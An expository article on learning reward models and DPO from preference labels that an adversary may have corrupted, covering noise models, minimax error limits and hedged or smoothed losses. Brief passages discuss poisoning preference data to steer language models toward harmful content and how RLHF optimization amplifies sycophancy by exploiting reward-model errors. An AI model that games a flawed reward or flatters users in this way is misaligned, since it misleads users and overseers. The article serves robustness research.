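# Learning preference models when the labeller may be an adversary

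## Preference labels, wrong labels and worst-case rules

Preference learning fits a model to records of which of two options people liked better. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use preference learning to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. It suits this purpose because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But some records are wrong because raters hurry, misread instructions or press the wrong button, and a few raters may lie. To deal with this, some statisticians assume that an adversary can change a limited share of the records in the most damaging way, then look for the learning method that has the smallest loss in that worst case.

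### From comparisons to rewards

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a labeller preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from the PRISM dataset. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One language model's answer is "Jacob Zuma", and another's is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change. The labeller preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record how strong the preference was or the reason for it.

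A reward model scores responses. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its last layer with a layer that outputs a single number, and they fit it so that preferred responses score higher. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies chess ratings. It makes the chance of preferring one response the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

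P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 0.85 gives A a 70% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding five points to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Labels therefore can't determine the absolute level of the rewards, however many are collected.

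For each label, the margin m is the model's reward difference in favour of the response the label says was preferred. It is negative when model and label disagree. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood amounts to making the average of the logistic loss

ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m))

as small as possible. At m = 2 the loss is 0.13, and at m = −2 it is 2.13. The slope of the curve shows why wrong labels are a nuisance. At m = −5 a small change in the margin moves the loss about 148 times as much as it does at m = 5. Reversing a label on which the model was confidently right therefore does more than remove a good example. It puts in its place an example with nearly the greatest influence that a single label can have.

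Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same loss without a separate reward model. In the older procedure, developers first fit a reward model and then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to earn high reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. A number β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to that problem: the best policy π gives a response y the probability π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt, and this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The margin becomes

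m = β · [ln(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))],

and training minimizes ℓ(m) as before. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the margin is 0.1 · ln 4, or 0.14. The kinship is useful for theory. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, reduce both procedures, under linear modelling assumptions, to estimating the parameters of one logistic regression from bad labels.

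### An unexpected label need not be an error

Under the Bradley–Terry model, even an honest labeller is random. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives a standard explanation: a response's appeal at the moment of judgment is its reward plus a random disturbance, and the labeller picks the response that appeals more. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Labels therefore reveal the reward gap only relative to the size of the disturbance. Doubling both leaves every probability unchanged, so a gap of 0.85 can be a small difference that labellers see clearly or a large one that they see poorly.

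*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistent labellers are by having ten people repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same answer 51 times, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small, but the overall rate matches what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for honest labellers facing a reward gap of about 1.4. Such labellers would pick the favoured response four times in five, independently each time, and so would repeat an earlier choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

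Khorasani and colleagues also found that stronger preferences are more reproducible between people. In HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, a held-out annotator agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when the others' preference was weak and every time when it was stronger. These rates are far higher than 68%, but they cover only pairs on which all the other annotators agreed, which excludes many pairs that were hard to judge.

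In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it is defensible. They object to treating all inconsistent answers this way, because some people answer without having an opinion, and some answers depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options.

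When the labeller may be an adversary, a label is wrong if it differs from the one an honest labeller gave or would have given on that occasion, regardless of which response is better. If A has a 70% chance of being preferred to B, honest labellers are expected to choose B in 30 of 100 comparisons. Changing one of those 30 labels to A is corruption, even though it makes the data look more consistent.

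This makes it hard to tell from a dataset how much of it is corrupted. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimated noise rates for four public datasets: 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP. The last figure is close to the 50% expected from random labelling. But a single reversed label looks the same as a single honest vote for the less popular response. The same paper notes that ambiguous prompts bring more disagreement, so some of SHP's 48% is probably honest disagreement. This leaves little basis for choosing a limit on how much the adversary can corrupt.

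### The best rule in the worst case

A minimax rule is the learning rule with the smallest worst-case loss, where the worst case is taken over all the possible truths that the assumptions allow. The more familiar alternative is the rule with the smallest average loss. Finding it also requires a probability for each possible truth, and it may have a large loss in an unlikely case if its losses elsewhere are small.

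Suppose 70 of 100 labels comparing the same two responses favour response A. Taking the labels at face value, the logistic loss is smallest at a reward gap of ln(70/30) = 0.85. Now suppose an adversary may have flipped up to 10 labels. The true count for A would be 60 if all ten flips helped A and 80 if all ten hurt it, so, ignoring sampling error, the reward gap lies between ln(60/40) = 0.41 and ln(80/20) = 1.39. Any estimate in that range has its worst error at one of the two ends, so the minimax choice is the midpoint, 0.90, which is off by at most 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the face-value estimate.

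| Flips allowed | True count for A | Reward gap | Minimax estimate | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 5 | 65 to 75 | 0.62 to 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 60 to 80 | 0.41 to 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 50 to 90 | 0 to 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 40 to 100 | −0.41 to infinity | none | unlimited |

With 20 flips, the two responses may be equally good, so even the sign of the gap is uncertain. One more flip would allow B to be better. With 30 flips, every vote for B may be forged, and no finite estimate has a bounded error.

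Someone who thinks tampering is unlikely would choose a different estimate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody touched the labels, a 5% chance that ten flips helped A and a 5% chance that ten flips hurt it. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is then the average of the three gaps, weighted by these probabilities. That is 0.85, almost the same as the face-value figure, and it is nearly perfect if the labels are clean. The minimax estimate protects against the worst case, but with clean labels it is off by 0.05, or by 0.25 if it allows for 20 flips instead of ten.

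The minimax estimate of A's lead in the table rises as more tampering is allowed, which is surprising for a cautious rule. Because of the logarithm, the reward gap grows faster and faster as the count for A approaches 100, so widening the range moves its midpoint up. A hedged loss, which evaluates the training loss at the worst labels in the set, gives a different answer from the same possible labels. It is minimised by a lead of 0.41 for ten flips and 0 for twenty. Both rules are minimax, the first for the error of the estimate and the second for the training loss, so calling a method "minimax" means little without specifying the loss.

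More data of the same quality does not reduce the uncertainty from flipped labels either. With 10,000 comparisons, 7,000 of them for A and up to 1,000 flipped, the standard error from sampling falls from 0.22 to 0.02, but the flips still allow a range of 0.41 to 1.39. The range stays the same because an adversary who controls a fixed share of the labels can flip proportionally more of them as the dataset grows.

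The example is artificial in that nobody collects a hundred labels on each pair. After removing ties, Khorasani and colleagues counted 6,765 training prompts in HelpSteer2, an earlier release, and all but one had a single pair of responses. A reward model has to pool what it learns across prompts, and errors on one prompt can spread to similar ones.

The word "minimax" has a second use in this field. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "minimax winner", from social choice theory, for a policy that raters prefer at least as often as any rival policy when the two are compared. The opponents in that case are two policies, whereas in a minimax rule for wrong labels they are the learner and whoever or whatever corrupted the data.

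### Why assume an adversary

The simplest reason to plan for an adversarial labeller is that there may be one, since anyone who supplies labels can supply false ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) warns that outsiders could alter preference datasets to steer language models toward biased or harmful content. Zhou and colleagues list such poisoning as a source of bad labels, along with the innocent case of people who obscure their answers to protect their privacy. Their adversary can inspect the data before relabelling a fraction α of it.

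Most raters are presumably honest, and for them the stronger reason is that nobody knows the pattern of their mistakes. Independent errors that fall equally on both sides tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but errors that lean one way do not. Ghafouri and colleagues found in two datasets that inconsistency between a person's own answers was systematic and directional. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may also drift in the same direction, so that checking them against each other would not expose the drift. The paper offers a plan for testing this hypothesis but no evidence for it yet.

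A worst-case assumption covers all such patterns at once, provided that they stay within the limit. This matters because the same share of wrong labels can do very different amounts of harm. If one per cent of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over a large dataset, they do little harm. But in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, one per cent is 1,000 labels, enough to reverse every comparison on a topic that has 1,000 of them. The assumption also guards against patterns that no honest workforce would ever produce, which adds to the premium.

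The remaining reason is that, once the reward model is finished, training the policy is a search for high-scoring responses, and some responses score high because the reward model overrates them. The search therefore tends to find the reward model's errors, much as an adversary would, even if no rater is malicious. Liu and colleagues stress that accuracy on the comparisons in the dataset is not enough, because the optimized policy produces responses that were rare or absent there, and the reward model's error on those responses is what matters.

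Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out for language models' tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They proved that optimization makes agreement more frequent exactly when the original model's agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than its other responses. Because the exponential gives most weight to the top scores, a few badly overrated agreeing responses can make agreement more frequent even if the reward favours correction on average. The bias has to be in the learned reward already, and where the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, optimization has few agreeing responses to amplify. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

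Suppose a policy starts with equal chances of producing A and B. By the formula for the best policy, training it to the optimum with β = 0.1 on the face-value count of 70 to 30 makes it produce A about 4,800 times for each B. A count of 60 to 40 would give a ratio of 58 to 1. If an adversary had flipped 21 labels to raise A's count from 49 to 70, the policy would still produce A nearly every time, even though the original labels slightly favoured B.

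## What the labeller is allowed to do

Computer scientists have studied wrong labels since the 1980s, mostly for classification, where every example has one correct label. Their models of corruption differ in who picks the labels to change, what that person knows beforehand, and whether the examples can change too. For preference data, the most important difference is whether the limit on corruption applies to each comparison separately or only to the dataset as a whole, because a limit on the total lets an adversary concentrate all the corruption on one topic.

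### Random flips

In the mildest model, each label is wrong independently with the same probability ε, so nobody chooses which labels are wrong. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates this with a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers. An inspection occasionally misses a smuggler's contraband, or finds contraband that someone else has hidden in an innocent traveller's luggage.

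Suppose the official tries a rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers. The rule disagrees with a recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability d(1 − ε), or if the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − d)ε. The total probability of disagreement is ε + d(1 − 2ε). The correct rule has d = 0, so it has the lowest rate of disagreement, and picking the rule with the fewest disagreements works if there are enough examples. The flips only shrink the difference between good and bad rules, by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The number of examples that guarantees success grows with the inverse square of that factor, so going from ε = 0.2 to ε = 0.4 multiplies it by nine.

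The same calculation works for comparisons. Write Δ for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). An observed label favours A if the honest label was A and survived, or was B and got flipped:

P(observed label is A) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

When each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.1, a 70% preference looks like 66%, and a 95% preference looks like 86%. A learner that ignores the flips would estimate reward gaps of 0.66 and 1.83 where the true gaps are 0.85 and 3. A learner that knows ε can recover the true probability by subtracting ε from the observed probability and dividing by 1 − 2ε. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) calls this kind of corruption "reconstructible", and the same inversion gives a corrected loss.

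At ε = 1/2 the inversion divides by zero, and every label is a fair coin toss whatever the rewards are. Above 1/2 the labels become informative again, but they point to the opposite rule. Angluin and Laird remark that a learner could in principle notice this when the opposite rule is not among the candidates. In preference learning the learner can't notice it this way, because the negative of a reward function is also a reward function. Replacing Δ with −Δ and ε with 1 − ε leaves the formula above unchanged, so a reward function with 10% of labels flipped produces exactly the same data as its opposite with 90% flipped. The learner can tell which of the two is true only by assuming that most labels are honest.

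Estimating ε is also harder for comparisons. Angluin and Laird could estimate it from the data because their correct rule disagrees only with flipped labels. Honest labellers also disagree with each other, so a pair on which 66% of labels favour A might have a gap of 0.85 and 10% flips, or a gap of 0.66 and no flips. Only the pattern across many pairs could distinguish these cases, since with random flips the share of labels favouring the preferred option levels off at 1 − ε as the gap grows.

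### Random flips on purpose

Sometimes the learner knows the flip rate exactly, because the labellers flip their own answers. In randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, people reverse their true answer with a fixed probability so that nobody can be sure from a single record what they think. Zhou and colleagues use it to keep preference labels private, and it is the same model as random flips at a known rate.

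Their privacy standard is local label differential privacy. In its simplest form it requires each possible report to be at most e^κ times as likely under one true label as under the other, where a smaller κ means more privacy. Under randomized response that ratio is (1 − ε)/ε, which gives

ε = 1/(1 + e^κ).

At κ = 1, labellers reverse 27% of their answers, and measuring a nearly even preference takes about 4.7 times as many labels as it would without the reversals, for the same precision. At κ = 0, which is perfect privacy, ε reaches the barrier at one-half, where the learner can learn nothing from the labels because they reveal nothing about the labeller.

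An adversary may also tamper with the labels, either before or after the labellers randomize them. If the adversary acts before, the random flips dilute the tampering by the factor 1 − 2ε, just as they dilute the honest signal, and the learner's correction scales both back up. If the adversary acts after, the flips don't dilute the tampering, but the correction still magnifies it. At κ = 1, tampering with 5% of the labels after randomization shifts the corrected frequencies by up to 11 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues proved that tampering after randomization is the harder case for both reward modelling and DPO, and found the same in experiments with the language model GPT-2 Large.

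### Flips that depend on the label or the pair

Under class-conditional noise, the chance of a flip depends on the true label. Medical records fit this model if doctors miss a disease more often than they diagnose one that isn't there. In a comparison, the two classes would be "the first response is better" and "the second response is better", which differ only in where the better response appeared on the screen.

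Suppose raters favour the response shown first. They record the wrong answer in 20% of the cases where they prefer the second response and in 4% of the cases where they prefer the first. If software shuffles each pair, the response they prefer comes first half the time, whichever response it is. The pair's label therefore flips with probability (20% + 4%)/2 = 12%, which is ordinary random noise with ε = 0.12. Datasets that store each comparison as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response don't have two classes.

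Shuffling doesn't help with errors that depend on the content, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer without reading it. The standard model for these errors, called Massart noise, gives each pair x its own flip probability ε(x), up to a ceiling ε_max below one-half. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent model in which an adversary controls each label with probability ε_max and decides which of those labels to flip without having seen the sample. The adversary can make some pairs noisier than others, but can't raise any pair's flip probability above ε_max.

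Because every flip rate is below one-half, the observed majority on each pair is still the honest majority. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the corresponding result for classification: the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the clean labels, if the learner can represent any function. The paper also shows that this holds only for a probability threshold of one-half. To tell whether a probability exceeds 70%, the learner has to know the flip rate of each example.

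This gap is serious for reward models because they are also used to rank responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose A's true reward is 3 higher than B's, and C's is 0.85 higher than B's. An adversary flips 40% of the labels comparing A with B and leaves the labels comparing C with B unchanged. A now wins 59% of its comparisons with B, and C wins 70%, so the fitted reward gaps are 0.37 and 0.85. The reward model therefore ranks C above A, although A's true reward is 2.15 higher. The majority label is still correct for each pair, and no number of additional labels on these two pairs would fix the ranking.

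Menon and colleagues also analysed noise that is most frequent on the closest calls, which they consider a reasonable model of human annotators. Under their conditions, examples keep their order from least to most probable, and the reversal above can't happen. This is somewhat reassuring about careless raters, but an adversary would have no reason to concentrate errors on close calls.

Under Massart noise, the lowest error any learner can reach, measured against noisy labels, is the average flip rate, which is the error of the true rule, according to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025). But there is strong evidence that no fast algorithm can guarantee an error below the ceiling on the flip rate. If the average flip rate is 1% and the ceiling is 30%, the best practical guarantee is 30%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reach the ceiling, plus an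 error that shrinks with more data, for linear classifiers. They extend the method to a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry with linear rewards, if the logistic curve is flattened to run from ε_max to 1 − ε_max. Their theorem requires every pair to be some distance from a tie, and it covers which response wins, not the size of the reward gap.

Huber contamination replaces each honest label, independently with probability α, with a draw from a distribution that the adversary fixed in advance. In classification this is no worse than flipping labels, because the worst replacement for a correct label is its opposite. When honest labellers disagree, it is a stronger attack than random flipping. Random flips on a pair turn some votes for B into votes for A as well as the reverse, whereas the Huber adversary can make every replacement a vote for B. If a share p of honest labels favour A,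 this reduces the observed share to (1 − α)p. The adversary can therefore reverse a majority for A if p is below 1/(2(1 − α)), but not if p is above it. This threshold is about 56% for α = 0.1 and 62.5% for α = 0.2.

### A budget for the whole dataset

The adversaries described so far control at most a fixed share of the labels on any one pair. Strong contamination has no such per-pair limit. The adversary inspects the whole dataset and then changes up to a fraction α of it, choosing the changes that do the most damage. Zhou and colleagues use a version in which the adversary can change only the labels.

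Suppose that 20% of comparisons set a concise answer against a detailed one, and that labellers either always prefer the concise answer or always prefer the detailed one. An adversary with α = 10% flips half of the labels on this topic, so they split evenly in both cases. The rest of the dataset is also the same in both cases, so a learner cannot tell which preference is the true one, however many comparisons it has. If it commits to an answer, it will be wrong on the whole topic in one of the two cases, which is 20% of comparisons, or twice α.

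*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) proved the best-known limit in the field: no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2α against an adversary who corrupts a fraction α of the data and may replace examples as well as flip their labels. The argument works even if the adversary only flips labels. In classification, the limit is attainable given enough data. The true rule and the rule with the fewest disagreements each disagree with at most a fraction α of the labels after corruption, so they differ on at most a fraction 2α of the examples.

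Letting the learner answer with probabilities can halve the loss. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, points out that in the proof the adversary produces coin-flip labels while the learner must give a firm answer. A learner that answers 50:50 on the disputed topic is wrong half the time in either case. Blanc proved that allowing probabilistic answers lowers the best achievable error against label flips from 2α to α. A reward model can do the same by giving concise and detailed answers equal scores. A learner that must give firm answers can come close by tossing a separate coin for each example, as long as no single example makes up much of the data.

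An adversary needs to flip fewer labels when honest labellers disagree. If 70% of honest labels on a topic favour one side, flipping 20% of the topic's labels produces an even split. In general, an adversary who can corrupt a fraction α of the dataset can evenly split a topic that makes up α/(p − 1/2) of the comparisons, where p is the share of honest labels that favour the majority side. That is 2α when labellers are unanimous but 5α when they split 70 to 30, so corrupting 1% of a dataset is enough to hide the majority view on a topic with 5% of the comparisons. However, a wrong answer loses less reward where preferences are weak.

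Random flips at a known rate never produce this kind of ambiguity. As long as ε is below one-half, a larger reward gap always means a higher observed probability, so one can distinguish two different gaps with enough labels. If 10% of the labels on the topic above had been flipped at random, the split would have been 90 to 10 in favour of the true preference.

Under strong contamination the adversary sees the data before changing it, but this adds less to the harm than one would expect. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) shows that any learner that withstands an adversary who must commit to a plan before the data exist can be made to withstand one with the same powers who sees everything. It is enough to collect a much larger dataset and train the learner on a random part of it. When only labels can change, the size needed doesn't depend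 on how many prompts and responses are possible, but it grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, so a method that needs 10,000 comparisons would need something like 10^16. Some increase is unavoidable for certain problems, though the fourth power may not be. Keeping a dataset secret therefore has some practical use, but it doesn't reduce the minimum error, because the adversary in the example could have planned the attack knowing only which topics would come up.

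### When the responses can change too

People who contribute whole comparisons, with their own prompts and responses, can do more than flip labels. In 1985, Leslie Valiant proposed a model of this, now called malicious noise. The adversary gains control of each example independently with probability α and may replace that example with anything. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume that the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of examples and the current state of the learning algorithm.

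They proved that a learner can guarantee an error of τ only if α, the fraction of bad examples, is below τ/(1 + τ). For 90% accuracy, fewer than about 9% of the examples can be bad. This is again because two possible truths can produce the same data. Suppose there are 1,000 honest comparisons, 100 of them on one topic, and the adversary adds another 100 on that topic with the opposite preference. The topic is now tied at 100 to 100. The adversary controls one-eleventh of the data, or 9.1%, and the learner risks being wrong on 10% of honest comparisons. Inventing examples gets around the limit on each pair. If this adversary could only change labels, the same budget would reach only about 9% of the labels on the topic, and the honest majority would remain.

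Nasty noise, the model of Bshouty and colleagues, is another name for strong contamination. The adversary sees all the examples and picks which ones to replace, so it can remove honest comparisons on a topic as well as add fake ones. The error floor rises from α/(1 − α) under malicious noise to 2α, or from 11% to 20% when α is 10%. If the learner can answer with probabilities, Blanc's optimal errors are half of α/(1 − α) for malicious noise and 1.5α for nasty noise. The error for nasty noise drops to α if the learner also has a trustworthy sample of unlabelled examples. Developers who send out their own prompts and responses for labelling can also reach α by keeping a copy, because the adversary can then change only the labels.

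Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how much harder learning becomes for fast algorithms when the adversary can also remove examples, in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* If the learner needs to succeed on only one known distribution of examples, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are problems that fast algorithms can solve with a given rate of malicious noise but not with a thousandth of that rate of nasty noise. These problems are artificial, and the difference shrinks to a factor of about two for learners that ignore contradictions, meaning that adding the same example once with each label has no effect on them. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't ignore contradictions, because under the logistic loss, two opposite labels on the same pair together pull the reward gap toward zero.

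The name a paper gives its corruption model can be misleading. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) say in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that they use Huber contamination, but their attacker inspects the data and then alters any fraction α of it, including the responses, which is strong contamination. Changes to the responses also make their task harder in practice. They fit rewards by repeatedly setting aside the comparisons least likely under the current estimate. This works only if the labels alone are corrupt, so they first have to filter the responses.

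The table gives the best result a learner can hope for under each model with unlimited data and computing time. The errors in the last three rows are the shares of examples misclassified when each example has one correct label. They can be higher for comparisons on which honest labellers disagree.

| Model | Who picks the wrong labels | What the chooser sees | Can responses change? | Strongest guarantee |
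|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, known ε below 1/2 | Nobody | Nothing | No | Exact reward gaps |
| Class-conditional flips, known rates adding up to less than 1 | Nobody; the rate depends on the true label | Nothing | No | Exact reward gaps |
| Massart noise | An adversary sets a rate below 1/2 for each pair | The possible pairs, but not the sample | No | The right winner on each pair compared |
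| Huber contamination, labels only | Chance picks a share α; an adversary sets the replacements | The possible pairs, but not the sample | No | The right winner where the honest majority exceeds 1/(2(1 − α)) |
| Strong contamination, labels only | An adversary picks any share α | The whole dataset | No | Error of 2α, or α with probabilistic answers |
| Malicious noise | Chance picks a share α; an adversary rewrites it | The examples so far and the learner's state | Yes | Error of α/(1 − α), or half that with probabilistic answers |
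| Nasty noise (full strong contamination) | An adversary picks any share α | The whole dataset | Yes | Error of 2α, or 1.5α with probabilistic answers |

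## Training against the worst labels

The limits in the table apply to any learner, however it works. To train a reward model, a developer also needs a loss to minimize, and one option is to build the adversary into it. This turns training into a game. The learner picks a model, and the labeller then picks the labels that make the model's training loss as large as possible, from an allowed set around the recorded ones. The learner anticipates this and chooses the model that has the smallest loss after the labeller has moved:

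minimize over models [ maximum over allowed labels of the training loss ].

The part in brackets is the hedged loss. With the logistic loss, one line of algebra is enough to find the worst subset of labels to reverse, even though n labels have 2^n possible subsets.

### What a flip costs

Reversing a label changes its margin from m to −m. Because 1 + e^m equals e^m · (1 + e^(−m)), the loss changes by

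ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^m) − ln(1 + e^(−m)) = m.

Flipping a label therefore raises the loss by exactly its margin, m. At m = 2, the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13. Labels that contradict the model's prediction have negative margins, so flipping them would lower the loss, and the adversary does not flip them.

Suppose the adversary may flip each label with any probability up to ε. Flipping with probability q adds qm to the expected loss, so the worst choice is q = ε if m is positive and q = 0 if it is negative. This gives

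hedged loss = ℓ(m) + ε · max(m, 0).

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, derived this formula as one part of a larger training method for language models. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so more confidence always looks better. For positive margins the hedged loss has slope ε − 1/(1 + e^m), and it stops falling where that slope reaches zero, at

m = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

This margin is 2.20 for ε = 0.1, at which the model gives the preferred response a 90% chance. It is 4.60 for ε = 0.01 and 0 for any ε of one-half or more.

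In DPO, a margin of 2.20 still allows large changes to the policy. At β = 0.1, the model reaches this margin when training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so making each word of a 200-word preferred response about 12% more likely is enough, if the probability of the rejected response stays the same.

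An adversary with a budget for the whole dataset can do more damage. If it may flip k labels anywhere, it chooses those with the largest margins, and the added cost is the sum of the k largest positive margins. Take four labels with margins 3, 2, 0.5 and −1:

| Flips allowed | Margins of the flipped labels | Added cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 5 | 6.96 |
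| 3 | 3, 2 and 0.5 | 5.5 | 7.46 |
| 4 | 3, 2 and 0.5 | 5.5 | 7.46 |

An adversary who may flip each of the four labels with probability 25% can add only 0.25 × 5.5 = 1.38 to the expected loss, even though this also allows one flipped label on average.

With one flip allowed, training treats the label with margin 3 as reversed and lowers that margin until another is just as large. If the model could set each margin independently, all four would end up at ln 3 = 1.10, the same value as under the 25% limit on each label. The two rules give different models because comparisons share features, so changing one margin changes others. The budget rule then penalizes only the labels with the largest margins.

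### Label smoothing

Developers were already using a close relative of the hedged loss. In label smoothing, the learner acts as if each recorded label had a probability ε of being wrong. Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper, proposed this for preference data in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. By the identity above, the loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm.

The smoothed loss equals the hedged loss wherever m is positive, and has its minimum at the same margin. The two differ only on labels that the model disagrees with. At m = −5 and ε = 0.1, the hedged loss is 5.01 and the smoothed loss is 4.51. The smoothed loss is lower because it gives some weight to the possibility that the label is wrong and the model right, which the hedged loss excludes because it is computed for a worst-case labeller.

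Smoothing adds to the effect of random errors, although people sometimes describe it as a correction for them. Suppose honest labellers always prefer A and random errors reverse 10% of their labels. The ordinary loss is then minimised at a reward gap of 2.20, whereas without the errors the gap would grow without limit. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces the gap further, to 1.52. A corrected loss would undo the errors on average and increase the gap.

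The hedged loss doesn't identify wrong labels either. Once the model has learned the right pattern from other comparisons, a wrong label usually has a negative margin. The hedged loss equals the ordinary loss at negative margins, so the wrong label affects training as strongly as it would without the hedge.

### Why the worst case is the most uncertain one

Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid published a general theory of such games in 2004. In the simplest version, a forecaster announces the probabilities of an event, an adversary picks the true probabilities from an allowed set, and the forecaster is scored by the logarithmic loss. Under fairly mild conditions, the forecaster's best choice is the member of the set with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event, it is highest at 50:50 and zero when the outcome is certain. Grünwald and Dawid extended the result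 to other losses, each with its own version of entropy.

If a label is 90% to 100% likely to be right, the most uncertain possibility is 90%, which gives the margin of 2.20. The theory also explains the hedged estimates in the earlier example, where 70 of 100 labels favour A. With up to ten flips allowed, the most uncertain share of honest votes for A is 60%, which gives the gap of 0.41. With up to 20 flips, the range includes 50%, so the best forecast is a tie.

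The entropy is also the lowest expected loss that the learner can guarantee. At ε = 0.1, the learner achieves this with a margin of m = 2.20, where the expected loss is 0.11 if the adversary never flips the label and 0.33 if it flips the label as often as the limit allows.

*Adversarial Label Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2018) applies the same kind of game to classification without trusted labels. The learner starts from several rough indicators and an expert's upper limit on the error rate of each. Doctors know, for example, that obesity is a sign of diabetes and roughly how often that sign is wrong. The adversary may choose any labels that keep every indicator within its limit, and the learner minimizes its expected error on the worst of them. If the recorded preference labels are the only indicator and their error limit is α, the adversary has the flip budget described above, with k =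 αn, but may also flip labels partially.

In a toy problem with two examples to classify, Arachie and Huang used two indicators, each with an error limit of 40%. The learner's solution had an expected error of about 34% in the worst case. They then added two slightly altered copies of one indicator. A majority vote would have counted the copies as new evidence, but the learner's solution didn't change because the copies ruled out almost no labels that the original hadn't already ruled out. Similarly, in preference data, several raters with the same bad habit shouldn't count as independent evidence.

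If the error limits are correct, the worst-case loss is also an upper bound on the loss on the true labels, because the true labels are in the allowed set and the adversary picked the worst labels in that set. This holds for any pattern of errors within those limits. If a limit is too low, the bound may fail, though Arachie and Huang found that their classifiers still beat the indicators when the stated error rates were wrong.

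However, the certificate bounds the loss and doesn't guarantee that the learner recovers the reward. Suppose again that 70 of 100 labels favour A, but an adversary may have flipped up to 30 of them. The hedged loss is smallest at a reward gap of 0, where the certified loss is ln 2, or 0.69. That bound is correct, but the true gap could be anything from −0.41 to infinity.

Hedging against ten flipped labels gives a gap of 0.41 even if nobody touched the labels and the true gap is 0.85. The certificate also covers only the comparisons in the training set, so it doesn't bound errors in the rewards of new responses that a policy produces once a developer optimizes it.

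### Hedging the labels in DPO

Shankar and Fiterau's *Self-Concordant Preference Learning from Noisy Labels* applies the idea to preference learning for language models. It uses "concordant losses" to learn the optimal model under an adversarial labeller, and reports that this is more effective than common algorithms at various noise levels.

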